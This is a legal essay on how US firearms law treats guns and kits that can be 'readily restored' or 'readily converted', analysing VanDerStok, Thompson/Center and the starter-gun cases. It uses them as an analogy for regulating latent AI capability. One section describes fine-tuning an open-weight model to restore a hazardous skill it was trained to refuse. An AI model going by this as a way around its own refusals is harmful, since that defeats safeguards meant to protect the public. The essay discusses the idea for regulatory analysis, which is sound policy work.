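# "Readily restored" and "readily converted" in US firearms law as a precedent for judging latent AI capability

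## The firearms definitions and the question they raise for AI

United States law regulates some objects as guns before they work as guns. The National Firearms Act (NFA), a 1934 statute on machine guns and a few other kinds of weapon, covers a gun that cannot fire automatically today if someone could readily restore it to do so. The Gun Control Act (GCA), the 1968 statute on the ordinary firearms trade, covers a weapon that cannot yet fire a bullet if someone could readily convert it to do so. Neither statute defines "readily". Courts, gun makers and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that classifies firearms, have argued for about fifty years over how much work the word allows. Legislators writing rules for artificial intelligence face a similar choice, because what a model does at release can differ a good deal from what it would do after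 modest further work.

### The wording and its three tests

Section 5845(b) of the Internal Revenue Code defines a machine gun as a weapon that "shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to shoot" more than one shot automatically, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". The Gun Control Act's definition of a firearm, in section 921(a)(3) of the federal criminal code, covers any weapon that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to expel a projectile" by means of an explosive. It counts starter guns, which normally fire blanks at sporting events, as weapons.

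Each definition contains three tests, and an object that meets any one of them falls under the statute. The function test concerns what the object does now, so a gun that fires a burst at one pull of the trigger is a machine gun, whatever its maker intended. The design test concerns what the maker built it to do, so a machine gun with a jammed mechanism still qualifies. The readiness test concerns what somebody could make it do without too much trouble. ATF's *What Are "Firearms" Under the NFA?*, a chapter of the agency's handbook, describes a readily restorable gun as one that does not work now but would work again once someone replaced missing or defective parts. The chapter says that the case law "is not specific" and that a gun can meet the test even if restoring it takes some skill, tools and parts.

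The NFA's 1934 definition of a machine gun had only the function and design tests. *DEWAT Firearms and How They Are Regulated Under Federal Law*, an article by the firearms lawyers Ficaretta and Reeves, one of them a former ATF counsel, quotes the text. In a 1968 amendment, Congress added the clause on restoration, which is the readiness test, and extended the definition to the frame or receiver of a machine gun.

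The frame (on a handgun) or receiver (on a long gun) is the main structural part of a gun and houses the firing mechanism. The Congressional Research Service's *Privately Made and Unmarked Firearms* (2022) notes that the serial number goes on this part. The GCA treats the part as a firearm in its own right, even when a dealer sells it alone. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), which upheld ATF's rule on weapon parts kits (sets of parts, some unfinished, from which a buyer can build a working gun), the U.S. Supreme Court supposed that Congress presumably singled out the frame or receiver for its role in building a gun. The NFA gives this treatment only to machine guns, so the bare receiver of a machine gun is legally a machine gun even though it cannot fire.

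From 1945 the government let returning servicemen keep captured guns once an investigator had supervised their deactivation, and a 1950s tax ruling declared these guns "harmless ordnance curios" outside the NFA. Ficaretta and Reeves explain that this reasoning no longer worked for machine guns after 1968, because a deactivated machine gun still has a receiver. The NFA does keep a category of "unserviceable" firearms, which owners can transfer free of tax, but a gun qualifies only if it cannot fire and cannot be readily restored, so the exemption depends on the same uncertain word, "readily", as the definition.

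A maker who is unsure whether a product is a regulated firearm can submit it to ATF, which responds with a classification letter. Under ATF's 2022 rule, someone who submits an unfinished frame or a kit must also send any templates, tools, instructions and marketing materials that the seller makes available with it. Judges have the final say on what the statutes mean. In the machine-gun case described below, the appeals court interpreted the statutory text without relying on ATF's reading.

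### What follows from the label

The GCA's requirements fall mostly on businesses. Companies that import, make or deal in firearms generally need a federal licence, must keep records of their sales and must run background checks before they hand a gun to a private buyer. Importers and manufacturers must also give each gun a serial number. The background checks are meant to keep guns from criminals, while the records and serial numbers let police trace a gun found at a crime scene to its buyer. A person who makes a gun at home for personal use does not have to put a serial number on it, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). So if an almost finished gun does not yet count as a firearm, neither the company that sells it nor the customer who finishes it has to give it a number.

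The NFA burdens owners more heavily. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Firearms Act and P.L. 119-21* (2025), a buyer must send ATF fingerprints and photographs, undergo a background check and wait for approval before taking possession, and the weapon goes into a central registry. Possession of an unregistered NFA weapon is a crime, and since 1968 the law has provided no way to register a weapon that one already possesses unregistered, according to ATF's *National Firearms Act*.

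Machine guns are also subject to a near-total ban. Since 19 May 1986, civilians may own only those lawfully possessed before that date. *United States v. Morgan* (2025), a Tenth Circuit ruling that rejected one man's challenge to the ban, gives ATF's count of about 234,718 registered machine guns that private individuals can still transfer. The real number may be substantially lower, because the count may include guns that no longer work or have left the country. In April 2026 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, voted 10 to 7 against rehearing a challenge to the ban. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Signals Interest in Challenge to Machine-Gun Ban* (2026) reports that two of the ten judges in the majority were willing to consider such a challenge in future.

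Congress cut the NFA's $200 tax to zero from January 2026 for everything except machine guns and destructive devices such as grenades. On 5 August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the power to tax therefore no longer justified requiring registration of the untaxed weapons, according to *$0 Tax Left NFA with No Constitutional Basis* (Halbrook, 2026), an article by a gun-rights lawyer. The ruling applies only to the plaintiffs, according to OPB's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026). Because machine guns are still taxed, the ruling doesn't affect the "readily restored" clause that covers them.

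The consequences of meeting the "readily" test thus differ greatly between the two statutes. A company whose kits are found to be readily convertible needs a licence, paperwork and serial numbers, whereas the owner of a rifle found to be readily restorable can face forfeiture and prosecution, with no way to register it. Nothing in the wording requires judges to read "readily" more strictly in the second statute, though one might expect them to.

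### Why Congress went beyond present function

Most of these duties apply when a firearm is sold or transferred. If only working guns counted as firearms, a seller could leave the last step of making one to the customer and owe no background check. Congress had seen something similar before it wrote the 1968 definitions. The Senate Finance Committee's *Machine Guns and Short Barreled Firearms* (1952) reported that effective control of automatic weapons had pushed criminals towards sawed-off shotguns. They bought standard shotguns from legitimate dealers and shortened them by simple work, which gave them the kind of weapon Congress had meant to control while avoiding the act's penalties.

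Closing that route requires a definition that goes beyond present function, which is easy to check. The further the definition goes, the more people it covers whose objects are harmless as they stand and who may not know that the law applies to them. Taken far enough, this logic would make any piece of steel in a machine shop a firearm. ATF's 2022 rule avoids that by excluding unformed blocks of metal and other raw material that nobody could yet identify as an unfinished part of a weapon.

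### Restored and converted

The NFA's machine-gun clause uses "restored" where the GCA uses "converted". A gun can be restored only to a function it once had, but it can be converted to one it never had, as when someone makes a starter gun fire bullets.

In *United States v. TRW Rifle 7.62X51MM Caliber*, as published by FindLaw, the dispute was over which state of a rifle counted as its original one. The military had cut up some M-14 machine guns, and a dealer had joined the halves into rifles that fired one shot per pull of the trigger. ATF seized one from its owner, Mark Brown, on the ground that someone could readily restore it to automatic fire. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used the dictionary definition of "restored", which is to put something back into "a former or original state", and Brown agreed. He argued that the original state was the rifle as the dealer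 had rebuilt it, which had never fired automatically, so any automatic fire would be new. The court instead treated the M-14s that had supplied the halves as the original. It thought it absurd that someone could escape the statute by cutting a machine gun in two and rebuilding it as a gun that could be made automatic again.

That reasoning hardly applies to a semiautomatic rifle made from new parts, because the rifle has never fired automatically. ATF classifies some of these rifles as machine guns under the design test. In its handbook, ATF interprets "designed" to include weapons that have never worked as machine guns but have features that make automatic fire possible after a simple modification. The NFA also treats conversion parts, which make a semiautomatic gun fire automatically, as machine guns by themselves.

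"Converted" is broader than "restored." In its reply brief in the parts-kit case, the U.S. government (2024) treated completion, assembly and restoration as types of conversion and noted that its opponents did not dispute this. Congress plainly knew both words, because it used them in the same section of the NFA, referring first to restoring machine guns and, a few paragraphs later, to large-bore weapons that may be "readily" converted.

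### Latent capability in an AI model

None of these statutes or rulings mentions AI. The comparison is an analogy, and no court has drawn it.

Suppose a company trains a language model that is good at finding security flaws in software and then, before release, trains it to refuse such requests. The skill is now a latent capability, meaning something the model does not do as supplied but could do after further work on it. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, usually to test it, and may involve better prompts, added tools or more training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. It changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine its output. Who can do this work depends on how the model is released. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, but if the model stays on the company's own computers, outsiders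 can work on it only in the ways the company's service permits.

The distinction between restoring and converting carries over fairly well to this example. Further training that brought the flaw-finding back would restore a function that the model had before the company taught it to refuse. Training that gave the same skill to a model that never had it would be conversion. The company could also adapt Brown's argument and maintain that its model's original state is the version it released, including the refusals.

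A rule about dangerous capability has to fix which condition of the model counts, and there are three candidate standards:

- Demonstrated capability is what the model has been seen to do as supplied. The flaw-finding model would escape this standard for as long as its refusals held. The evidence is simple to judge, but a developer who tests lightly will find little.
- Reasonably elicitable capability is what the model would do after modest work. Whether the standard caught the example would depend on how much time, money and skill the rule allowed, which is the dispute over "readily" again. A 2023 US definition of a dual-use AI model, since revoked, took this approach by including models that someone could easily modify.
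- Merely possible capability is anything the model might do after any amount of work. The example would fall under it, but so would a great many harmless models, since enough retraining can turn one model into something close to a new one. Its nearest counterpart in firearms law is the unformed block of metal, which ATF leaves out.

The design test has no obvious place on this list. A company may build a general-purpose model without a specific task in mind, and the skill that worries a regulator may be one that nobody intended.

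### Four views from the firearms disputes

In 2025, seven Supreme Court justices concluded that ready conversion is enough, so at least some kits are already firearms before the buyer assembles them. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, judging the object as it stands. According to the Congressional Research Service, he thought that a parts kit is not a weapon and that something a buyer could turn into a frame is not yet a frame. A third view classifies an object by the purpose for which its maker built it, regardless of how much work remains. The fourth view is that an open-ended test doesn't give people fair notice of what the law forbids. Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas accepted this view in August 2026. According to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026), he found ATF's 2022 rule too vague for due process and contrary to the right to bear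 arms.

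## The view that ready conversion is enough

Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, which the Supreme Court decided 7–2 on 26 March 2025, is the most authoritative version of the view that an object can be a firearm once somebody could easily finish it. The case concerned only the Gun Control Act and two parts of ATF's 2022 rule, on weapon parts kits and on partly complete frames and receivers.

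### Why ATF wrote the rule

When Congress passed the GCA in 1968, few people could make a reliable gun at home, because the machinery, materials and designs cost too much. In the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, Gorsuch took this history from ATF's explanation of its rule and added that 3D printing and stronger plastics had since allowed companies to sell kits that buyers finish at home. Some of these companies claimed that a kit is not a firearm and that none of the GCA's duties applied to it. The kits appeal to hobbyists and also to people who want a gun that police can't trace.

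The resulting guns are usually called "ghost guns". Law-enforcement agencies submitted about 1,600 of them to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The government told the Court that its attempts to find the owners had almost entirely failed. Some of the rise may reflect closer attention from police, since the figures count only the guns they sent in. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people think serial numbers matter less for tracing than ATF suggests.

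Gun makers, home gunsmiths and others sued before the rule took effect. A federal judge in Texas struck it down, and the Fifth Circuit largely agreed, holding that the act does not cover any kit, however complete or easy to assemble. Howe (2025), in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on "ghost guns"*, notes that four justices, including Gorsuch, would have left the judge's order in force while the government appealed. But Gorsuch later wrote the opinion that upheld the rule.

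The challengers brought a facial challenge, meaning that they attacked the rule as a whole rather than its application to a particular product. The government argued that such a challenge fails if the rule is lawful in at least some of its applications. The challengers never disputed this in their briefs, so the majority accepted it for this case. Gorsuch therefore needed to identify only one kit and one frame that the act clearly covers.

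### Whether a kit is a weapon

Gorsuch found two requirements in the act's definition of a firearm. The object must be a "weapon", and it must pass the function test, the design test or the readiness test. A weapon is an instrument of combat, so the first requirement alone excludes an industrial tool or a toy, even if it uses an explosive to fire something.

His example was Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained everything needed to build a semiautomatic pistol. In an ATF test, a person who had never encountered the kit built a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions available online. This was a single trial, and the opinion doesn't mention how much the person already knew about guns, so a complete beginner might take longer.

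The finished pistol was plainly a weapon, but the challengers denied that the unassembled kit was one. Gorsuch's first reason for counting the kit as a weapon came from ordinary English. "Weapon" is an artifact noun, a word for a thing that people make, and speakers tend to identify such things by what they are for. An author may ask a friend's opinion of her new novel when she has only an unfinished manuscript. Someone back from IKEA may talk about the table he bought before he has assembled it. A rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. In each case everyone can see what the thing is meant to be, and Gorsuch thought this was just as clear for a kit with a name like "Buy Build Shoot".

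The theory behind this came partly from Tobia, Schneider, Waldon and colleagues (2024), who supported the government in their *Brief for Professors and Scholars of Linguistics and Law as Amici Curiae*. They explained that the meaning of an artifact noun includes what the thing could do and how people make it. For example, "Noel began a novel" can mean that Noel started to read one or started to write one, although "novel" has the same sense in both. They also reported a survey of hundreds of Americans, in which 65% described incomplete, unassembled kits as firearms. The share rose to 73% when respondents saw the statute's words about design and ready conversion.

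The majority cited the brief but left out the survey, which would have given its argument only limited support. The reported percentages are for the word "firearm", but the dispute was over "weapon". About a third of people did not call the kits even "firearms", and more than a quarter still did not when shown the statute's words. The higher rate of agreement also came from showing people the design test and the readiness test together, so we can't tell which test changed their minds.

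Gorsuch's other two reasons came from the statute. It counts a starter gun as a weapon, so the word must cover at least one thing that needs work before it can shoot a bullet. Congress also added the readiness test to the function test, and that addition would be pointless if every weapon already worked.

In Gorsuch's view, the challengers' best reply was that Congress mentions parts when it means to cover them. The same act expressly covers combinations of parts for silencers and destructive devices, but its clause on weapons does not mention them. Gorsuch agreed that this makes the weapons clause narrower, and ATF conceded that it could not regulate a trigger, barrel, stock or magazine sold alone. But the narrower clause can still cover a kit that contains all the parts.

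The challengers also argued that a kit has no working frame and so cannot be a weapon. Gorsuch answered with an imaginary gun that is complete except for one easily added screw in its frame. Such a gun would surely be readily convertible, he reasoned, so the act can't require a working frame. Thomas, in dissent, pressed the further objection that other criminal laws on firearms make little sense when applied to a box of parts. Gorsuch replied that someone might buy a kit to assemble for a planned robbery, and that a silencer is legally a firearm even though it can't be unloaded.

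### The starter gun as a yardstick

Gorsuch then turned to the second requirement and used the starter gun to work out what "readily" means. Since the act lists starter guns, they must pass at least one of the three tests, or listing them would have no effect. They generally fail the function and design tests because the maker has deliberately blocked the barrel. That leaves the readiness test, so the work of turning a starter gun into a working firearm must count as ready conversion. An earlier appeals court had accepted that someone without special knowledge could do that work in less than an hour, and Gorsuch added that everyday tools were enough. The Buy Build Shoot kit takes no more time, effort, expertise or special equipment, so he concluded that it must pass too.

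The starter gun here is a reference conversion, a known conversion against which to measure others. It doesn't set a number of minutes, and nothing in the opinion makes an hour the limit, so a kit that took ninety minutes might or might not qualify. Anything at least as easy to convert as the starter gun qualifies, but something harder might too, since Congress had no reason to list the hardest conversion it meant to cover. At the oral argument in October 2024, according to the Supreme Court's transcript, the government described the covered kits as ones that a buyer can convert with common tools, "often in under an hour", which allows for some that take longer.

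The comparison also involves several quantities, including time and skill. The case was easy because the kit was no more demanding than the starter gun in any of them. Another kit might take ten minutes but need a trained machinist, or take a whole weekend of work that anyone could do. The starter gun settles neither case, because the comparison does not establish how to weigh time against skill.

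### Where the hour came from

The figure of less than an hour comes from an expert's estimate in *United States v. Mullins* (Colloton, 2006), in which the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction of Ben Mullins, a felon whom police had found with a starter gun in a Missouri church. An ATF expert visually inspected the gun and estimated that a person without specialised knowledge could convert it in "easily less than an hour", and that he could do it himself in minutes. Mullins's own expert agreed that visual inspection was a proper method. The Supreme Court thus compared a timed trial of one kit with an expert's estimate for one starter gun.

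Mullins's side had also suggested that the gun was not readily convertible because the work was too dangerous. Colloton thought it fair for the prosecutor to respond that some criminals would take the risk. The government did not have to prove that Mullins intended to convert the gun, only that someone readily could.

In an older case, federal agents seized 16,179 starter guns in December 1969 from Goodwin Lee, who imported them from Italy without a licence to deal in firearms. Government witnesses tested eighteen of the guns, picked at random, and found that each could be converted in under fifteen minutes. The judge relied on these tests in the trial ruling, *United States v. 16,179* (1970). Lee objected that eighteen was too small a sample, but he called no witnesses. In the appeal ruling, *United States v. 16,179 Molso Italian .22 Caliber Winlee Derringer*, Lumbard (1971) put the longest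 time at twelve minutes. He thought reasonable people would agree that such guns were readily convertible, "whatever else that term may mean".

Gorsuch cited the appeal ruling only for the fact that starter guns have blocked barrels. If he had compared the kit with Lee's guns, its 21 minutes would have been longer than any of them took to convert. He could have pointed out that government agents and a firearms expert converted Lee's guns, whereas the person who built the kit had never seen one before. But then the outcome would have depended on how much allowance to make for skill, the kind of judgement his comparison avoided.

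### An example or an exception

Lee's case also shows that starter guns differ in how easily they can be converted. ATF had earlier examined three of his handmade samples and approved them as non-firearms. The factory-made guns used poorer metal and were easier to convert. The manufacturer had warned Lee that one of two models was not difficult to convert and that the other was almost impossible to convert. Lee then ordered more than 20,000 of the first and none of the second. In *Mullins*, Colloton doubted one of the prosecutor's arguments because it would have made every starter pistol a firearm.

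If a starter gun falls under the act only when someone can readily convert it, courts can't use starter guns to define "readily", because they must already know what the word means to tell which starter guns count. The majority's reasoning still holds if Congress was thinking of ordinary starter guns and assumed that most of them would qualify. That reading is plausible, since otherwise there was little point in mentioning them. But ordinary starter guns vary in how long they take to convert, so two judges could both follow the majority and still measure a kit against different starter guns.

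Thomas argued instead that a starter gun isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, so Congress added one "outlier" to the definition and did not permit courts to add more. That can be a fair way to read a definition. For example, a law that defined "vehicle" to include a horse would not also include a cow. The objection weakens Gorsuch's inference from the starter gun that "weapon" covers unfinished things in general. It has much less effect on his inference about "readily", because even an odd item has to meet the rest of the definition, and a starter gun can generally do so only through ready conversion. The majority therefore has a strong case that the kit is quick enough to build. Its case that the kit is a weapon depends more on ordinary English and on the fact that Congress wrote a readiness test at all.

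### Partly complete frames

The second part of the rule was harder to defend from the text, because the act's clause on frames and receivers contains no readiness test. Gorsuch again used a Polymer80 product as his example, this time a partly complete pistol frame. A novice with common tools could finish it "within minutes", according to evidence in the record. Gorsuch printed a photograph of it below one of a finished frame and asked, "What else would you call it?" He argued that "frame" is also an artifact noun and that an ordinary speaker would use it for the unfinished product.

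Gorsuch also relied on the act's requirement that manufacturers and importers put a serial number on the frame or receiver of each firearm. The act defines "firearm" to include some unfinished weapons as well as silencers, which have no frame in the usual sense. "Frame or receiver" in the serial number provision therefore has to cover some unfinished or unusual items, and he saw no reason to read the phrase more narrowly in the definition.

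ATF's practice also supported this view. The agency had treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades, including in classification letters from the early 1990s, and the challengers told the Court that they had no "quarrel" with that practice. Gorsuch thought this concession nearly decided the argument against them. It certainly weakened their case, because they were attacking the whole rule but had accepted that some unfinished frames count as firearms.

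In this half of the opinion, the Polymer80 product counts as a frame because it is already so close to being one, and the few minutes of work needed to finish it are evidence of how close it is. The starter gun plays no direct part in this reasoning. Gorsuch said that ATF may not regulate every set of parts that someone could turn into a frame given enough time, tools and expertise. He did not decide whether the agency may consider the tools and instructions that come with the product.

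### The problem of the heap

Gorsuch admitted that his reasoning has a limit, and he compared the difficulty of locating it to an old puzzle. If someone keeps removing grains from a heap of sand, at some point there is no longer a heap, though it is hard to say which grain made the difference. Similarly, a few lines of prose are not a novel, and hardly anyone would call a pile of unfinished logs a table. Some kits lack essential parts, and finishing them takes unusual equipment and a lot of time and expertise. At some point a kit is too incomplete or too awkward to assemble for the act to cover it, but Gorsuch declined to say where that point lies.

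Whether a kit is a weapon depends partly on how much of the gun is present, and whether it can be readily converted depends partly on how hard the remaining work is. A kit might contain every part and still require a skilled gunsmith, or it might lack one essential part that any hardware shop sells. The Buy Build Shoot kit was complete and easy to assemble, so it offers little guidance on kits that are only one or the other.

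The Court held only that the act covers some kits and some partly complete frames, including the two Polymer80 products, so the rule was not invalid as a whole. Gorsuch added that Congress doesn't always use artifact nouns to include unfinished things. He also refused to extend the reasoning to the National Firearms Act, which has different wording and addresses different problems, so the ruling gives ATF no power to treat the receivers of AR-15 rifles as machine guns.

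The challengers asked the Court to apply the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Gorsuch is perhaps the Court's strongest advocate of that rule, as Howe observes, but he thought the text was clear on the question before him. He accepted that ambiguities might arise later in borderline cases.

Eight of the nine justices agreed that applying the rule to the kit and the frame was consistent with the act. They included Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented because he was not certain that the majority had used the right test for a challenge to an agency's rule. Alito described the kit and the frame as extreme cases and stressed that the Court had not held that the act covers any others. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could settle more of the matter by amending the definition to specify which partly complete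 firearms it includes.

### Evasion

Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority and wrote separately, partly to answer Justice Brett Kavanaugh's worry that businesses acting in good faith might not know whether the rule applied to them. She wrote that firearms companies had complied with the GCA for more than half a century, but that some manufacturers had recently tried to get round it by selling kits and frames that were easy to finish. In her view the act "does not tolerate such evasion", and the rule only confirmed what was already clear. A company in real doubt could ask ATF to classify its product, and failing to ask might suggest that it was breaking the law wilfully.

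The U.S. government had made much the same argument. At the hearing, it quoted sellers who called their products "ridiculously easy to assemble" and promised a working gun as little as 15 minutes after the buyer opened the mail, with no serial number or background check. In its reply brief, it argued that a company is selling firearms if its kits take minutes to convert and it designs and markets them for that purpose.

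This is a good argument against the Fifth Circuit's position that no kit can count as a firearm. Congress passed the GCA partly because criminals were avoiding state laws on in-person gun sales by ordering guns through the mail, and an exemption for every kit would have reopened a similar route. The argument is less useful for deciding where the line should go. Some seller will stop just short of any line a court draws, and whether that is evasion or compliance depends on where the line is. Sotomayor and the government also relied on what sellers intended and how they advertised, neither of which affects how long the work takes.

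### What this view would mean for an AI model

By analogy, a regulator who adopted the majority's view would judge a latent capability by comparing the work needed to bring it out with a known reference task. Suppose a legislature chose the fine-tuning that had restored a hazardous skill to a particular open-weight model, and recorded the time, computing power, data and expertise it took. A new model that needed no more of any of these would count as having the skill at release, even if the model as supplied refused to use it. The regulator would not have to pick a number of hours in advance, but would still have to judge models that needed somewhat more work, or less time and more expertise. The starter-gun cases also suggest recording who did the reference task and timing it rather than estimating, since an inspection of one starter gun led to an estimate of under an hour, while tests of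 others took twelve minutes or less. The reference task might also need regular review, because work that is difficult when a legislature chooses it can become much easier, as making a gun at home did after 1968.

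## The view that only the object as it stands counts

In *VanDerStok v. Garland* (2023), the Fifth Circuit concluded that the Gun Control Act's definition of a firearm covers no parts kit and no unfinished frame. Judge Kurt Engelhardt wrote the opinion for a unanimous panel of three. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the same definition sixteen months later, and Justice Thomas defended much of Engelhardt's reasoning in his dissent. Both judges argued that the act's readiness test applies only to something that is already a weapon, and that it does not apply to frames at all. Neither claimed that a gun must be able to fire before the act covers it, since the act plainly contains that test.

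### Frames and the missing words

The argument is stronger for frames than for kits. The readiness test appears in the definition's clause on weapons but not in the next clause, which covers only "the frame or receiver of any such weapon". Courts generally presume that such an omission is deliberate. Thomas added that the act's definitions of silencers and destructive devices mention combinations of parts, so the frame clause is the only one of the four with no broadening language. ATF's rule nonetheless counted as a frame anything that someone could readily convert to function as one.

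Engelhardt also thought the rule contradicted itself, because it covered parts that ATF admitted were not yet frames. Borrowing a line from the trial judge, he wrote that a part can't be "both not yet a receiver and a receiver at the same time". Thomas made the same argument from the word "convert", which the government had defined as changing a thing into another form. He reasoned that if a piece of plastic must be changed to become a frame, it is not yet a frame.

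The majority replied with its argument about artifact nouns: an incomplete manuscript is a novel in one sense and not yet a novel in another, and if "frame" works the same way, the contradiction disappears. Thomas objected that people talk like this in casual conversation, but Congress drafts with more care. He cited an old customs case in which the Supreme Court applied one tariff to pearls drilled for a necklace and another to pearls already strung. But he accepted that Congress might sometimes use such a noun for an incomplete object, so the two sides disagreed only about what the rest of the act implied.

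Gorsuch's replies on the missing words vary in quality. In one, he noted that the frame clause refers to "any such weapon" and that some of those weapons are unfinished. He took this to suggest that their frames could be unfinished too. Thomas answered that starter guns and dismantled rifles usually have working frames, so a broad meaning of "weapon" doesn't imply a broad meaning of "frame". Thomas seems right about this.

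Gorsuch's argument from the serial number requirement is stronger. He imagined a handgun that is ready to shoot except for a few minutes' work on its frame. If that gun is a firearm because someone can readily convert it, the act requires a serial number on its "frame", and the only frame it has is the unfinished one. Thomas could explain why silencers are a special case, since they have no real frame and ATF had to designate a part to carry the number. But to answer the handgun example, he has to deny that a gun without a working frame is a weapon, which is one of the points in dispute.

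Part of the argument from the missing words still holds. The majority accepted the Polymer80 frame because it was nearly finished, and did not endorse the ready-conversion wording that ATF's rule applies to frames. The maker of a less finished product could still argue that the test for a frame is how complete it is, regardless of how easily someone could finish it.

### Kits and loose parts

Thomas took "weapon" to mean something to fight with, and he thought an unassembled kit was no more useful in a fight than the unformed block of metal that ATF exempts. Engelhardt relied more on history. The Federal Firearms Act of 1938 covered a gun and "any part or parts" of one. In 1968 Congress replaced those words with "the frame or receiver", and Engelhardt inferred that Congress had removed all authority over other parts, including collections of them. He noted that Congress still mentions combinations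 of parts in its definitions of machine guns, handguns and several other items.

A Senate report that Engelhardt quoted in a footnote supports Gorsuch's answer that a narrower clause can still cover a complete kit. The committee said it had changed the wording because controls over "each small part of a firearm" had proved impractical. That is a good reason not to keep records on springs and screws, but it has little bearing on a kit for a whole pistol. The change therefore shows little beyond what ATF had already conceded about loose parts.

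Engelhardt's reasoning on the readiness test depends on how much work a kit takes, so it can't justify his conclusion that every kit is excluded, however quickly it can be assembled. In 1993 the Fifth Circuit had treated a shotgun with its barrel removed as a firearm because someone could have put it together in thirty seconds. Engelhardt distinguished that case on the ground that a kit takes much longer and involves more steps.

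Thomas drew a clearer distinction, writing that a dismantled gun needs only assembly, while a kit needs work on the parts themselves. Gorsuch replied that a kit identical to Polymer80's but with a finished frame would surely count as a weapon. That is probably true, but it does little to weaken Thomas's argument, because the finished frame would already be a firearm by itself.

Thomas also printed two photographs of unfinished receivers that looked alike. Only the one that came with a drilling guide and drill bits was a firearm under ATF's rule. This result is hard to accept if only the object as it stands counts, since the metal is the same in both pictures. The majority left the point for a later case.

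### ATF's earlier reading

ATF itself had argued for much of this reading in January 2021, after the city of Syracuse and others sued over its policy of leaving some unfinished receivers unregulated. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for SJ* (2021), ATF said that the act "unambiguously excludes" unmachined frames and receivers. It also said that the readiness test appears only in the first clause, so an unfinished frame is not a firearm just because someone can readily convert it. Both Engelhardt and Thomas quoted that passage. The Southern District of New York paused the case that April in *City of Syracuse v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives* (2021) and removed the pending motions from the docket, but let the parties ask to refile them. A year later, ATF issued the rule that took the opposite position.

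Engelhardt called the reversal arbitrary. Thomas thought that ATF "was right the first time", and he quoted an earlier complaint by Gorsuch about an agency that changes its interpretation when the law has not changed. Gorsuch did not discuss the brief. The brief reflects badly on ATF and on the wording of its rule, but it does less to weaken the majority's conclusion about the Polymer80 frame, because ATF's argument in 2021 concerned receivers that nobody had machined, and ATF already treated some more advanced unfinished frames as firearms.

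Under that older practice, ATF judged how complete the sample was by comparing it with a finished firearm of the same type, ignoring any tools or instructions sold alongside. This was a looser version of judging the object as it stands, and the challengers accepted it. In the Syracuse case, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that later joined the challenge to the rule, had defended ATF's policy on blank receivers as consistent with what Congress intended.

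That concession is a problem for the strict version of the view, because if nothing can be both a frame and not yet a frame, ATF's older practice was unlawful too. Judge Andrew Oldham, concurring in the Fifth Circuit, acknowledged this, saying it was unclear how the act permitted ATF to regulate a frame that was, say, 81% complete. He still preferred the older practice, often known as the 80% rule, because people could predict its results. Despite the name, the guidance he quoted depended on whether one area of the receiver was still solid metal. ATF had published photographs showing the difference, so a buyer could compare a product with them instead of guessing how long someone else would take to finish it.

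### A pistol sold with a kit

Thomas also argued that even if the majority's reading was possible, the act was at most ambiguous, so the Court should apply the rule of lenity and resolve the doubt in the challengers' favour. He relied on *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co* (1992), a Supreme Court case under the National Firearms Act.

Thompson/Center made a single-shot pistol and, for a short time in 1985, a kit containing a shoulder stock and a 21-inch barrel. With the pistol and the kit, an owner could in minutes make either a long-barrelled rifle, which the NFA does not regulate, or a short-barrelled one, which it does. ATF advised the company that the pistol and kit together already counted as a short-barrelled rifle. The company paid the $200 tax on one set and sued for a refund, arguing that such a rifle isn't made until someone assembles it. A federal appeals court agreed.

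The company won in the Supreme Court by five votes to four, but Justice David Souter's opinion, which two other justices joined, rejected its main argument. The NFA defines "make" to include manufacturing and "otherwise producing" a firearm as well as putting one together, so Souter concluded that making must cover more than final assembly. On his reading, a complete set of parts that can become only a short-barrelled rifle counts as a firearm under the Act, and so does an ordinary gun packaged with a part whose only use is to turn it into a regulated weapon. He thought the statute would serve almost no purpose if it did not cover such cases.

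Thompson/Center's set was different because it had an obvious lawful use for someone who wanted both a pistol and a regular rifle. Souter found nothing in the statute or its history that settled whether the mere possibility of making a regulated rifle was enough, so he applied the rule of lenity. He noted that although the case was about a tax, the same definition carries criminal penalties, even for people who do not know they are breaking the law.

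Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Thomas, agreed with the result but found the ambiguity at an earlier step. The definition of a machine gun mentions unassembled parts, and he doubted that such parts count under a definition that does not mention them. The four dissenters would have applied the law to any collection of parts that someone could readily assemble into a short-barrelled rifle. Seven of the nine justices therefore accepted that a complete kit for a regulated gun can count before assembly, and Souter noted this majority.

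The case therefore supports Thomas less than he suggested in 2025, because he followed Scalia's opinion, which only he and Scalia supported. Under Souter's reasoning, a kit whose only evident use is to make a pistol seems to be the kind of complete set of parts that counts as a firearm. That reasoning doesn't fully apply to the GCA, though, because Souter relied on the NFA's definition of "make", a word the GCA's definition of a firearm doesn't use.

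In *VanDerStok*, Gorsuch found no ambiguity and did not discuss *Thompson/Center*. The rule of lenity could still help the seller of a borderline kit, though perhaps less than it helped Thompson/Center in 1992, because several GCA penalties apply only to people who know their conduct is unlawful.

Lenity can also give odd results. In his analysis *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co*, Halbrook, who argued the case for the company, reports that Justice John Paul Stevens dissented but would have ruled for the company in a criminal case. Under Stevens's approach, the same pistol and kit would be a short-barrelled rifle for tax purposes but not in a criminal prosecution.

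Souter also rejected an argument that resembles Sotomayor's later one about evasion. The government had argued that complete kits must be taxable because manufacturers could otherwise avoid the tax. Souter replied in a footnote to the Supreme Court opinion that anyone may avoid a tax by staying outside the law that imposes it, and that evasion means failing to pay a tax on something the law covers.

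### Alito's separate objection

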